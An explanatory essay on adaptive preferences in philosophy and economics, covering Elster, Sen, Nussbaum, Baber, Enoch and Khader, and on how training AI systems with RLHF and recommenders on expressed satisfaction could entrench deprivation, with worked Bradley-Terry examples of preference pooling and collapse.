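# Detecting Adaptive Preferences from External Evidence in Preference-Learning Systems

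## What are adaptive preferences and preference-learning systems?

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by a person's limited options, so that they no longer want what was out of reach. Philosophers and economists took up the idea in the early 1980s because it challenged an assumption common in both fields, that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Someone who has learned to want very little can get everything they want and still be hungry, ill or overworked.

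A preference-learning system infers what people want from their choices or ratings, and its developers optimise it to provide that. Chatbots get much of their manner from this kind of training, and the feeds of video and shopping sites work similarly. These systems learn from expressed satisfaction, which is any signal a person gives that an outcome was good, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, a survey answer or a choice between two responses. If deprivation has lowered what it takes to satisfy someone, their lower standard may shape what the system learns, and the system may then keep supplying the little they have come to accept. How often this happens is an open question, as is whether anyone could detect it from evidence other than the person's own word, and whether outsiders should try.

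### Where the idea comes from

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who illustrated it with La Fontaine's fable of the fox and the grapes. A nearly starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used the fable to challenge utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody shuts him out of the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping him out.

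The fable is slightly off as an illustration, as the preface to the 2016 edition points out. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour holds a false belief. A fox who simply stops wanting them makes no mistake, and on a want-satisfaction view he is doing fine. Elster's interest is in the lost desire. The adjustment happens behind the fox's back, by a mechanism he neither chose nor notices, whereas a Stoic or a Buddhist sets out deliberately to want less. (Philosophers disagree about whether this hidden origin is what makes adaptation bad, or whether the badness lies in what the person ends up without.)

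The economist Amartya Sen approached the problem by asking how to measure living standards. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen does not believe that such a person is doing well just because he is happy. In his view, happiness is only one part of a good life.

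Sen also argued that people whom society has treated badly tend to lose the courage to desire what luckier people desire with confidence. A person may therefore lack a desire because they have lost hope, while still valuing the thing as much as anyone. If we compare people by how far their desires are fulfilled, someone who has trimmed their desires to fit a bad situation can score as high as someone who demanded a great deal and got it. Sen thought this comparison was unfair to the first person. He still held that desires have "evidential value" in some contexts, and said the trouble with using them to compare people is "not impossibility, but distortion". He proposed looking at capability instead, meaning what a person is really able to do or be.

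Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the capability idea alongside Sen, supplied the case that later writers argue over most. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her book *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes meeting Jayamma, a woman in Trivandrum, in the south Indian state of Kerala. Jayamma had carried bricks at a kiln for about forty-five years. She moved 500 to 700 bricks a day, twenty at a time on a plank on her head, for no more than five rupees. Men typically did this work for a while and then moved up to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter work and paid up to twice as much. Nobody considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Jayamma's husband usually spent his income on tobacco, drink and meals out, so she supported the children and also did the housework. By her middle sixties she was a widow and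 could no longer carry bricks. The village office refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, but her sons refused to support her.

A later chapter of the book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, treats Jayamma as someone who had adapted. Nussbaum writes there that Jayamma did not complain or protest, did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad, and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. In the introduction, however, Jayamma feels that she has a bad deal and sees no way of changing it, and she rejects domestic service because a servant's alliance is "with a class that is your enemy". She may therefore have kept all her earlier preferences, and her silence at the kiln is consistent with both accounts.

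### Four explanations for one rating

Suppose Ana takes a bus to work. It is often late, and the trip takes 75 minutes. A train would take 25 minutes, but a monthly pass costs more than she can afford. When a travel app prompts her to rate the trip each evening, she always gives it five stars.

She may have undergone a ranking change, meaning that the outcome she prefers of the two has changed. She wanted the train when she moved to the suburb. After some years without it, she has come to think of trains as hectic and to like her seat on the bus, and she would now take the bus if the fares were equal. This is an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, in which an option that is out of reach loses its appeal.

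Or her standard may have changed. A standard change is a change in how good an outcome must be before a person calls it satisfactory, with the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Suppose that in her first year Ana would have scored a train journey 6 out of 10 and the bus 3, and that today she would score them 10 and 7. She still prefers the train by the same margin. But the bus now scores higher than the train would have then, so someone comparing only the scores might conclude that Ana is better off on the bus today than she would have been on the train in her first year. In his lectures, Sen described the general case of a person who ranks all bundles of goods identically in two periods but gets more utility from every bundle in one of them. He argued that ranking things by utility is different from adding up utility, and that the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same life.

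Ana may also not know about the train, in which case her wants have not adjusted to anything. Nobody she knows takes it, the app does not list it, and she assumes that getting into town takes an hour and a quarter.

The last possibility is constrained choice, in which a person chooses the best of a poor set of options but still prefers something outside it. Ana knows about the train and would love to take it, but she cannot afford it. Her only other way to get to work is a two-hour walk, and she gives the bus five stars because it is much better than walking.

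A free train pass would distinguish some of these explanations. If Ana's ranking had changed, she would leave the pass unused. If her standard had changed, or if she had only ever lacked the money, she would use it the next morning. If she had not known about the train, she would use it as soon as somebody explained. Real histories mix these explanations, since years of constrained choice are a likely cause of a lower standard. Broad definitions do not separate them. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher of the capability approach, describes adaptation in the most general terms as a mismatch between a person's own assessment of their well-being and their objective situation (Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Ana's five stars could meet that description under any of the four explanations.

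The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that writers on development have repeatedly mistaken ignorance and constrained choice for adaptation. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defines a preference as a disposition to choose, given all the relevant information. By that definition, even the fox never changed his ranking, because he was always ready to jump for the grapes if they came within reach. He only got rid of his frustration. Jayamma, likewise, ranks a better job first, her present job without anger second, and her present job with anger last. The better job is not available, so she takes the second option. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of what Jayamma lacked "highly speculative".

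Baber gives a similar reading of malnourished women Nussbaum met in a village in Andhra Pradesh. The women had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme came to the village. They then began to protest to the local authorities. Nussbaum counts them as having adaptive preferences, though she also writes that they "knew no other way". Baber thinks they lacked information and acted once they had it.

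Baber's argument depends partly on defining a preference as what someone would choose when fully informed. By that definition, many apparent changes of ranking are not changes of preference, although Baber grants that genuine cases exist. But Baber also makes a prediction about behaviour, that Jayamma would have eagerly accepted a kiln loader's job. That prediction is untested because nobody ever offered her one.

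### How preference learning works

Developers use preference learning when they cannot write down what a good output is. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems are passable and there is no correct answer to compare them with, but people can still say which they like better. The standard way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and video games, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories now use it.

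A language model that can already produce fluent text writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a paid annotator, picks the better one. Some projects ask for ratings on a scale instead. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a record of little more than which answer won each comparison. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a pairwise choice doesn't show why the annotator preferred an answer or how strongly, and that the annotator cannot ask for something neither answer offers. For example, if Ana were given two bus timetables to choose between, she could not ask for the train.

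The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns from these judgments to give each output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(x) - r(y))))

Here x and y are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a person picks x over y. The reward model gives x the score r(x) and y the score r(y), each a single number with no natural unit. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If x scores one point more than y, people should pick x about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

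To fit the reward model, the computer uses the model's current scores to calculate the probability of the choice the annotator made in each comparison. It then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise these probabilities across the whole dataset. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

In the last step of training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because strange outputs can get high scores that no human judge would have given them. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. Both methods train the model to produce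 the kinds of answer that annotators preferred when they made their choices.

That target simplifies people's preferences in several ways. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses many dimensions of preference into one number and treats preferences as stable, although they change over people's lives. It also usually pools all annotators' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when the annotators do not represent the wider public, the result reflects a hidden rule for combining their preferences rather than society's view.

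A more basic doubt is whether the answers are preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often respond without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This kind of check targets noise and would do nothing about adaptation, since Ana, who consistently gives five stars every evening, would pass it.

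Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, mostly learn from behaviour. They record clicks, viewing time, skips, likes, purchases and return visits, and sometimes answers to a short survey. A typical system predicts how likely each of these responses is for each item it could show, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items first. A click resembles a pairwise choice in that the person picked this item over the others on the screen. But the system chose what was on the screen, so every click is to some degree constrained.

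Developers no longer train AI assistants on human approval alone. They also write principles for the model to follow and use other AI models to judge which of two answers fits those principles better. In constitutional AI, an early version that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and AI-made comparisons then replaced some human ones in fitting the reward model. For mathematics and programming, much of the reward comes from automatic checks of whether the answer is right. A worry about satisfied users therefore applies fully only to the part of training that relies on their satisfaction. The written principles could in theory correct for adaptation, or they could tell the model to defer to whatever the user says they want.

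### What external evidence is

External evidence is evidence about a person's adaptation other than their stated preferences. In Ana's case, it would include her income and the price of the pass, what she wanted when she first moved to the suburb, and what she does if the fare comes down. Her response to a lower fare is still her own choice, but it counts as external because her options have changed, so it can show something that her ratings of the bus cannot.

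For large groups, Robeyns suggests testing whether preferences and aspirations differ systematically across the social divisions where adaptation is most likely, such as class, caste and gender. She warns that even when they do, the adaptation cannot always be removed from the data. Living conditions also need careful measurement, because income alone can rank people in the wrong order. Sen imagines two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is worse nourished because of a parasitic disease.

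This sort of evidence is useful because people can express the same satisfaction in cases that call for different remedies. Ana might need a cheaper fare, a piece of information, or nothing at all. A system that works from her ratings alone has no grounds for offering anything except more buses. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, follows Sen in arguing that when planners use measures of utility as a benchmark, they bias development in favour of the status quo. AI adds a further problem, because the system may itself have helped to form the preference it is satisfying. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), judging alignment by satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want.

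External evidence can also lead outsiders to misjudge other people's lives. Robeyns cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that observers tend to treat an obstacle in someone's circumstances as a fact about her psychology, miss the trade-off she is making between goods, and overlook ways of flourishing that are unfamiliar to them. Baber thinks Nussbaum mistook a shortage of jobs in Trivandrum for a deformity in Jayamma's preferences.

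## When is adaptation objectionable?

Some adaptation is harmless. Nussbaum mentions a child who wanted to fly like a bird and gave up the wish, which spared him a lifetime of frustration. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, infers from this example that Nussbaum must object to something more than adjusting to one's limits. Something else must distinguish the child from a woman who no longer wants enough to eat.

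Philosophers disagree about what makes adaptation objectionable. Some think the fault lies in how the preference came about, and others in what the person has stopped wanting. A few doubt that adaptation is a fault at all. Anyone trying to detect objectionable adaptation from outside has to take a side, at least provisionally, because evidence that would settle a case on one account may be irrelevant on another. We can know that a woman is malnourished, for instance, without knowing whether she changed her mind without noticing.

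### Hidden causes

Elster objects that the fox's preference adjusts to the available options without his awareness. Elster calls a deliberate change of desires, like the Stoic's, "character planning" and thinks it is easier to reconcile with autonomy, which is roughly running one's own life. Learning differs from both. If Ana took the bus for a year and found that she could read on it, her new preference for the bus would be based on a fact about buses.

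Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. People keep what they have learned when their circumstances change again, but a preference that adjusted to a missing option should switch back once the option returns. In Baber's retelling, for example, Elster calls the fox's desire for the grapes unstable because it disappears when the fox thinks he can't get them and returns when he sees that he can.

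This complicates the test with the free train pass. If Ana's liking for the bus is only an adjustment to the price of the train, then by Elster's reasoning it could disappear soon after the pass arrives. She would then take the train, just as she would if her ranking had never changed. If she left the pass unused, that would suggest that she had learned to like the bus, or that an old adaptation had become a habit. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know what Ana wanted before, during and after her years without the train, and whether she had noticed herself changing.

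Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, doubts that an unconscious origin is a fault in a preference. Causes we are unaware of shape many of our preferences, perhaps all of them, and we don't usually consider those preferences worse for it. Deliberate adaptation can be troubling too. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, cites David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which someone whose options have shrunk drastically tries to eliminate the desires that now make them unhappy. Zimmerman thinks Elster has no way to distinguish this from healthy character planning.

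Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but explains it differently. He thinks adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. A man may not know that he likes cardamom because his grandmother baked with it, but he could find out and like it just as much. The fox, by contrast, could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he recognized that he does so because they are out of reach. Colburn can therefore grant that most preferences have causes we never notice, and object only to those that depend on our not noticing. He objects to these because the person has not decided on them for herself. He even accepts the case of someone who fails to change their own desires and turns to an expert in covert techniques, since they made that decision openly.

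An outsider could in principle test for covert influence by explaining to the person where the preference came from. Suppose someone showed Ana that she began to dislike trains in the month the fare rose. If her dislike then faded, it had probably depended on her not knowing its cause. If it persisted, she might have decided on it for herself, or she might not believe the explanation. The main difficulty is that the outsider would need to have the right explanation beforehand.

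### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch first asks what the objects of an adaptive preference are. In his example, a teenager ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third as careers, but learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music. If she then chooses philosophy over law, her ranking has not changed. She has adapted only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, and would choose it even if she could have been a great composer.

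The teenager would be changing her preference because it hurts to keep wanting something she can't have, not because she has learned anything new about philosophy or music. Enoch compares this to accepting money to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even. The payment is a reason to hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. He thinks adaptation is often irrational in this one respect. He doesn't think this makes the new preference any less her own, or makes adapting unwise, since she may well have a happier life.

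Enoch proposes that a preference lacks autonomy when an injustice to the person has shaped it in the appropriate way. He considers a young woman in a highly conservative society where women commonly eat too little so that their husbands and sons can have more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, and she may endorse the preference without reservation. On an influential view from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own when it agrees with her desires about what to desire, so this woman would count as fully autonomous. Enoch thinks her wholeheartedness may instead show how deep the oppression goes. The fox's preference passes Enoch's test because nobody wronged him. It would fail if Aesop had taken away grapes that the fox was entitled to and the fox had then stopped wanting them.

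The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes accidents. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and the captive comes to love playing, the injustice is incidental to that love and does not make it less autonomous. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a preference has less of it if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part relative to other causes. A person can also make a suspect preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

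Enoch looks at a preference's history because the same preference can arise in different ways. Another woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. Conversely, if somebody used unjust methods to give a person better preferences than they had before, those preferences would still not be fully theirs.

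Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society values his self-sufficiency, but he cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time the collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could win alone. Oppression directly produced this preference, yet it seems wrong to say that his activism is not autonomous. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. But Enoch says little about what that takes, so it is unclear whether the same could be said of the woman who endorses her hunger.

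Pettigrew has since proposed, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), that the difference lies in how the preferences are formed. Some people come to want what an unjust society demands of them because, if they only pretended to, they might slip up and be punished. Others grow up hearing everywhere that an unproductive life is worthless, and agree to dangerous surgery so that they can go on working. He thinks that consent based on such preferences is less than fully effective. He contrasts these people with Holt, who has never wanted children and has one only to escape pressure from a partner and penalties from society. Raising the child forces Holt to attend to it closely, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because Holt was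 still able to decide what to prefer, whereas threats leave people little room to decide and a closed information environment leaves them without the resources to do so.

This works well for the activist's case, since working with the group may have taught him what was good about it. But it requires evidence that is hard to get. Holt would report being glad to have had a child, and so would a parent who had learned to feel glad to avoid punishment.

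Pettigrew's other objection to Enoch is that his test may be circular. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, the roles open to men reward self-interest, and everyone grows up with moderate preferences that suit their role. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether we can take the women's contentment at face value. On Enoch's account, that depends in turn on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch does rule out defining an injustice by the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. The circularity is therefore harmless where there is independent evidence of a wrong, such as violence or a ban on paid work, but it is a serious problem where satisfaction is the only evidence, as it is for a system that has only ratings.

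To apply Enoch's test, an outsider would need to show that somebody wronged the person and that this wrong, rather than bad luck, shaped what she wants. Enoch calls the obstacles to finding this out "almost insurmountable" and adds that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable. Even if the outsider could show both things, that would not automatically justify overruling her. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word on one's own affairs. If a woman says she wants to become a man's third wife, injustice may have compromised her ability to live by her own deep commitments, but refusing to accept her answer would deny her the last word on her own affairs.

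### What the person has stopped wanting

Nussbaum never defines adaptive preferences, but her examples suggest a different kind of account. Terlazzo constructs a definition from her writings, using Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which includes being able to live a life of normal length, to have adequate nourishment and to plan one's own life. In Nussbaum's earlier work, an adaptive preference might be any preference that fails to recognise the value of something on the list. A narrower definition, which would suit the political views she later adopted, is that a person has an adaptive preference if she does not want something on the list and formed this attitude without having the capability for it.

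Both definitions distinguish the child from the hungry woman, because nourishment is on the list and flying is not. Neither requires knowing how a person's mind changed. This is an advantage in cases like that of the women in Andhra Pradesh, which accounts like Elster's fit poorly because the women's minds may never have changed.

An outsider would have to find out what the person is actually able to do, and legal rights are a poor guide. A girl may have a right to an education but live too far from the school, or have teachers who rarely turn up. The outsider would also have to establish that she does not want schooling, which her silence would not prove. The narrower definition does not require evidence that the deprivation caused her indifference, so it would also cover a girl who would have been uninterested in school even without the deprivation.

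Terlazzo objects that a state that endorses the list disrespects people who disagree with it. She grants that Nussbaum would not force anyone to live by the list, since governments are to provide opportunities, and a person with enough food may still fast for religious reasons. But Terlazzo thinks states also owe people recognition as authorities on their own good, and that a state withholds this if it declares that people who see no value in a listed item have misunderstood what makes life human. She gives the example that American citizens can live with the Constitution's rule of two senators per state as a practical arrangement, whatever they think of it, but the Declaration of Independence's claim that it is self-evident that all men are created equal separates citizens with true moral beliefs from those with false ones.

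Nussbaum later held that people with very different outlooks can accept the list for political purposes without agreeing on what a good life is. Terlazzo doubts that she keeps to this, since she still describes the capabilities as part of what makes a life "fully human". The example of the Declaration also suggests how much the objection might rule out, as few people want their state to be neutral about equality. Terlazzo allows that other obligations may sometimes outweigh the obligation to be neutral.

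Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines an adaptive preference by three conditions: it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and we believe that people might be persuaded to change it if they examined it critically and experienced better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions cause the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. For similar reasons, she denies that people with adaptive preferences are irrational or lack autonomy. In her view, they fail to want what is good for them only in some respects, and they often resist their oppression in ways that an outsider could support.

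The reviewer thinks Khader infers what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. Telling a woman that her preferences are not her own may be insulting or counterproductive, but that does not show that they are her own. Enoch similarly argues that the fault lies in her situation and need not reflect on her. In Khader's defence, she wants a definition that people working in development can use, so the effects of using it matter. The reviewer's other complaint is harder to answer. Khader allows that a choice motivated by an adaptive preference can be rational, and thinks that in such cases outsiders should change only the conditions. The reviewer asks why we should call these preferences adaptive at all, when the choices look like ordinary ones made under bad conditions.

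Khader's third condition is the hardest for an outsider to establish, because it is a prediction. An outsider could support it by looking at what people in similar positions came to want after their conditions improved. The condition also puts Khader in sharp disagreement with Enoch. If the woman who eats too little would keep her preference through any amount of discussion and any improvement in her life, Enoch might consider this oppression at its most complete, but by the letter of Khader's definition her preference is not adaptive. Khader concedes that people who really do not prefer to flourish are difficult cases for her theory, which relies on working out with them what flourishing would be.

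### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that the word "preference" covers too much. It proposes four terms instead: beliefs, choices, desires and values. The woman who eats too little could fit any of them. She might believe that men need far more food than they really do. She might choose small portions because her husband's family would punish her for taking more. She might have lost the desire for a full meal, or she might value self-sacrifice as part of being a good wife.

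Each possibility calls for different evidence and a different response. Information could correct the belief, and removing the threat would change the choice. Trying to change people's values is likely to cause the most inner conflict and distress, because their sense of who they are depends on those values. Some communities also hold certain values sacred and consider it a violation even to deliberate about them. This creates a difficulty for Khader's third condition, which involves asking people to examine their preferences critically.

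Satisfaction is different from all four. Enoch cites findings reported by the philosopher Peter Railton about people with a permanent colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. They are happier than they had expected to be, and than patients whose colostomy is temporary, but they would still prefer to live without one. Their standard for a good life may have changed, but their ranking has not, so Enoch does not count this as an adaptive preference. A researcher who had only their satisfaction scores could not tell that they would prefer to live without a colostomy.

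### Is adaptation the problem?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks others have been too quick to dismiss adaptive preferences. In his view, many of them are fully rational and worth satisfying, and the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. Enoch's teenager fits this view well. If she has come to love philosophy and is glad of it, it would be odd to tell her to give that love less weight because she once hoped to be a composer.

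On Bruckner's view, outside evidence plays only a small part, because the person's considered judgement decides whether an adaptive preference is objectionable. This is also the view's weakness, because the preference of the woman who endorses her hunger would count as unobjectionable, and so might those of anyone whose standards for judging their wants had adapted along with the wants. Requiring full information about every alternative might solve this problem, but hardly anybody's preferences would then meet that standard.

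Baber accepts that adaptation happens but thinks it is rare. For comparison, Baber describes a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm in which employees held hostage in the vault became attached to their captors and rejected help from officials. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation your values and morals change. The women in the literature on development, by contrast, took better options when these appeared. Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's examples, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she expected to be homeless if she left. Contrary to custom, her own family was willing to take her back, and once she knew this she chose to live with them.

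Baber therefore needs evidence of whether people take a better option once they know about it and believe it is real. Slow uptake proves little, since people whose lives have always been hard have good reason to distrust promises of improvement. A lack of desire is also no reason to leave people as they are. As a dieter, Baber no longer craves cheese, but would still be better off if there were a convincing low-calorie Stilton. Likewise, a woman who has stopped yearning for clean water would still be better off with it.

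The difficulty is that Baber counts so much as missing information. The share of Nigerian women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women who gave such answers were reporting the local code of conduct, and that education and access to media show people that other codes exist. That may be right, but if learning about another moral code counts as information, few cases short of Stockholm syndrome would count as adaptation.

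The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds that adaptation has no moral significance in itself. The cases above lend this some support. When adaptation seems objectionable, something else is usually wrong too, such as hunger or a threat. Few people object in cases like that of the child who wanted to fly, where nothing else is wrong. Enoch's view is closer to Dorsey's than it may appear, because he thinks that someone who has come to settle for very little may still be fully autonomous, as long as injustice didn't cause this and the person has no inner conflict over it.

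If Dorsey is right, an outsider should look directly for the hunger or the threat. But adaptation would still matter as a cause of the distortion Sen described, whether or not adaptation is objectionable in itself.

### What an outsider would need to know

| Account | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Elster | What the person wanted before, during and after the loss of an option, and whether they noticed the change |
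| Colburn | Whether the preference survives when the person learns its cause |
| Enoch | An injustice to the person, and its part in shaping the preference |
| Nussbaum | Which central capabilities the person lacks, and whether they want them |
| Khader | Conflict with basic flourishing, poor conditions when the preference formed, and grounds for expecting it to change |
| Bruckner | The person's own considered view of the preference |
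| Baber | Whether the person takes a better option that they know about and trust |
| Dorsey | The harm or wrong itself, with no separate test for adaptation |

Suppose Enoch's teenager is now a contented philosopher. She stopped wanting to compose without noticing, and she sincerely says she would choose philosophy even if she had the talent for music. Elster would call her preference adaptive. Colburn would agree, provided it depends on her not seeing where it came from. Enoch would find no injustice, and Nussbaum and Khader would have little to object to, since a career in philosophy is compatible with basic flourishing. Bruckner would be satisfied if she endorsed the preference on reflection. Baber would ask whether she would still turn down a career in music if one became possible. If she accepted it, Baber would suspect that she had preferred music all along.

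In a variant of this case, she had the talent, but every conservatoire she applied to rejected her because she was a woman and told her that she wasn't good enough. Her thoughts, feelings and life as a philosopher are the same as before. Khader would still have no reason to call her preference adaptive, because it remains consistent with basic flourishing, but Enoch would now say that it is less than fully her own. The evidence of this difference would be in the conservatoires' admissions records. Interviewing her would not reveal it, because she believes what the conservatoires told her.

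## How can training on satisfaction entrench deprivation?

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for workers whose employers pay them less than the law requires. A worker writes that she can't cover this month's rent. The assistant could explain how to claim the wages her employer owes her (answer x), or how to get by on her current pay (answer y). She may well need y tonight, but if the assistant gives everyone y for years, the employers keep the wages they owe.

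The charity asks workers to judge the answers and trains the assistant on the results. This could push the assistant towards y in several ways, depending on how the workers have adapted and what kind of signal the charity collects.

### When most raters have adapted

Suppose first that the charity collects pairwise choices. A worker who has not adapted values x one point more than y, so r(x) − r(y) = 1, and by the Bradley–Terry formula she picks x about 73% of the time. Other workers have undergone a ranking change. After years with no prospect of getting the money, they have stopped wanting to pursue it and would rather have budgeting tips. For them r(x) − r(y) = −1, and they pick x about 27% of the time. If 70% of the raters have adapted, x wins this share of all comparisons:

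0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.408

The reward model has only one score for each answer, so fitting it means finding the single difference that best explains a win rate of about 41%:

r(x) − r(y) = ln(0.408/0.592) ≈ −0.37

No worker has this preference, since every worker's difference is either 1 or −1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the result of such pooling the utility of a "mythical" user.

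If the developers then train the assistant only to maximise the score, it will give y to everyone, including the workers who want x. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer. The reward model scores that answer only slightly higher, but a model that maximises the score gives it every time. The paper calls it "preference collapse" when training almost eliminates the minority's answer. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this does the most damage to groups that are underrepresented in the preference data.

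The usual penalty for drifting from the original model reduces this effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the trained assistant's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave x and y equally often, the assistant gives x about 41% of the time with β = 1, but only about 2% with β = 0.1. The penalty also preserves the original model's tendencies. If that model gave x only 10% of the time, the assistant would give it about 7% of the time even with β = 1.

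Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and makes the model's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. In tests on two small language models, it reduced the mismatch, as they measured it, by 29% and 41%. With this penalty, the assistant in the wage example would give x 41% of the time, but at random, so a worker who wanted to claim her wages would still get budgeting tips more often than not.

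Adaptation has this effect only if deprived people are among the raters and enough of them have changed their ranking. If preferences are equally strong, "enough" means more than half. If the charity hired comfortable annotators instead, the workers' adaptation would not enter the data, though the annotators might misjudge what the workers need. The example also forces a choice between this month's rent and the unpaid wages, but a real assistant can cover both in one answer. A written principle requiring the assistant always to mention legal rights would have a similar effect.

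Workers could also pick y out of ignorance or because their choices are constrained. One may fear that her boss will fire her if she makes a claim, and another may need something that works by Friday. *Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that scarcity makes people give more weight to immediate relief and less to the longer term. All these workers could produce the same −1 in the data, and the assistant would end up giving y just as often. The fact that an assistant keeps people poor is therefore weak evidence that anyone's preferences have adapted.

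### What pooling does to the minority

Whether a rater has adapted is hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. The paper gives the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, and poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. The poorer students in this example want the information and have not adapted to going without it, but the richer users' feedback outweighs theirs.

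Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines such judgments by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below them. In preference learning, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. The reward model then ranks answers by Borda count. With only two answers, as in the wage example, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first.

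The Borda count gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the 30% of workers who have not adapted are desperate for the money, so that their difference is 5 instead of 1. They then pick x more than 99% of the time. Averaged over all workers, the difference is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of x. But x still wins only about 49% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks y first. The workers who have not adapted were already choosing x most of the time, so their stronger preference can add few wins.

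Pooling can be harmless if hidden context disturbs the value of every answer independently and in the same way, as random noise might. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. Deprivation is unlikely to meet this condition, because it lowers the appeal of the particular things that people could not get.

With three or more answers, the outcome also depends on which ones the raters compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, and collecting more data does not help. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider an electric car. The top response by Borda count was only the second or third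 choice of each political group, and a modest change in the mix of alternatives put a different response first.

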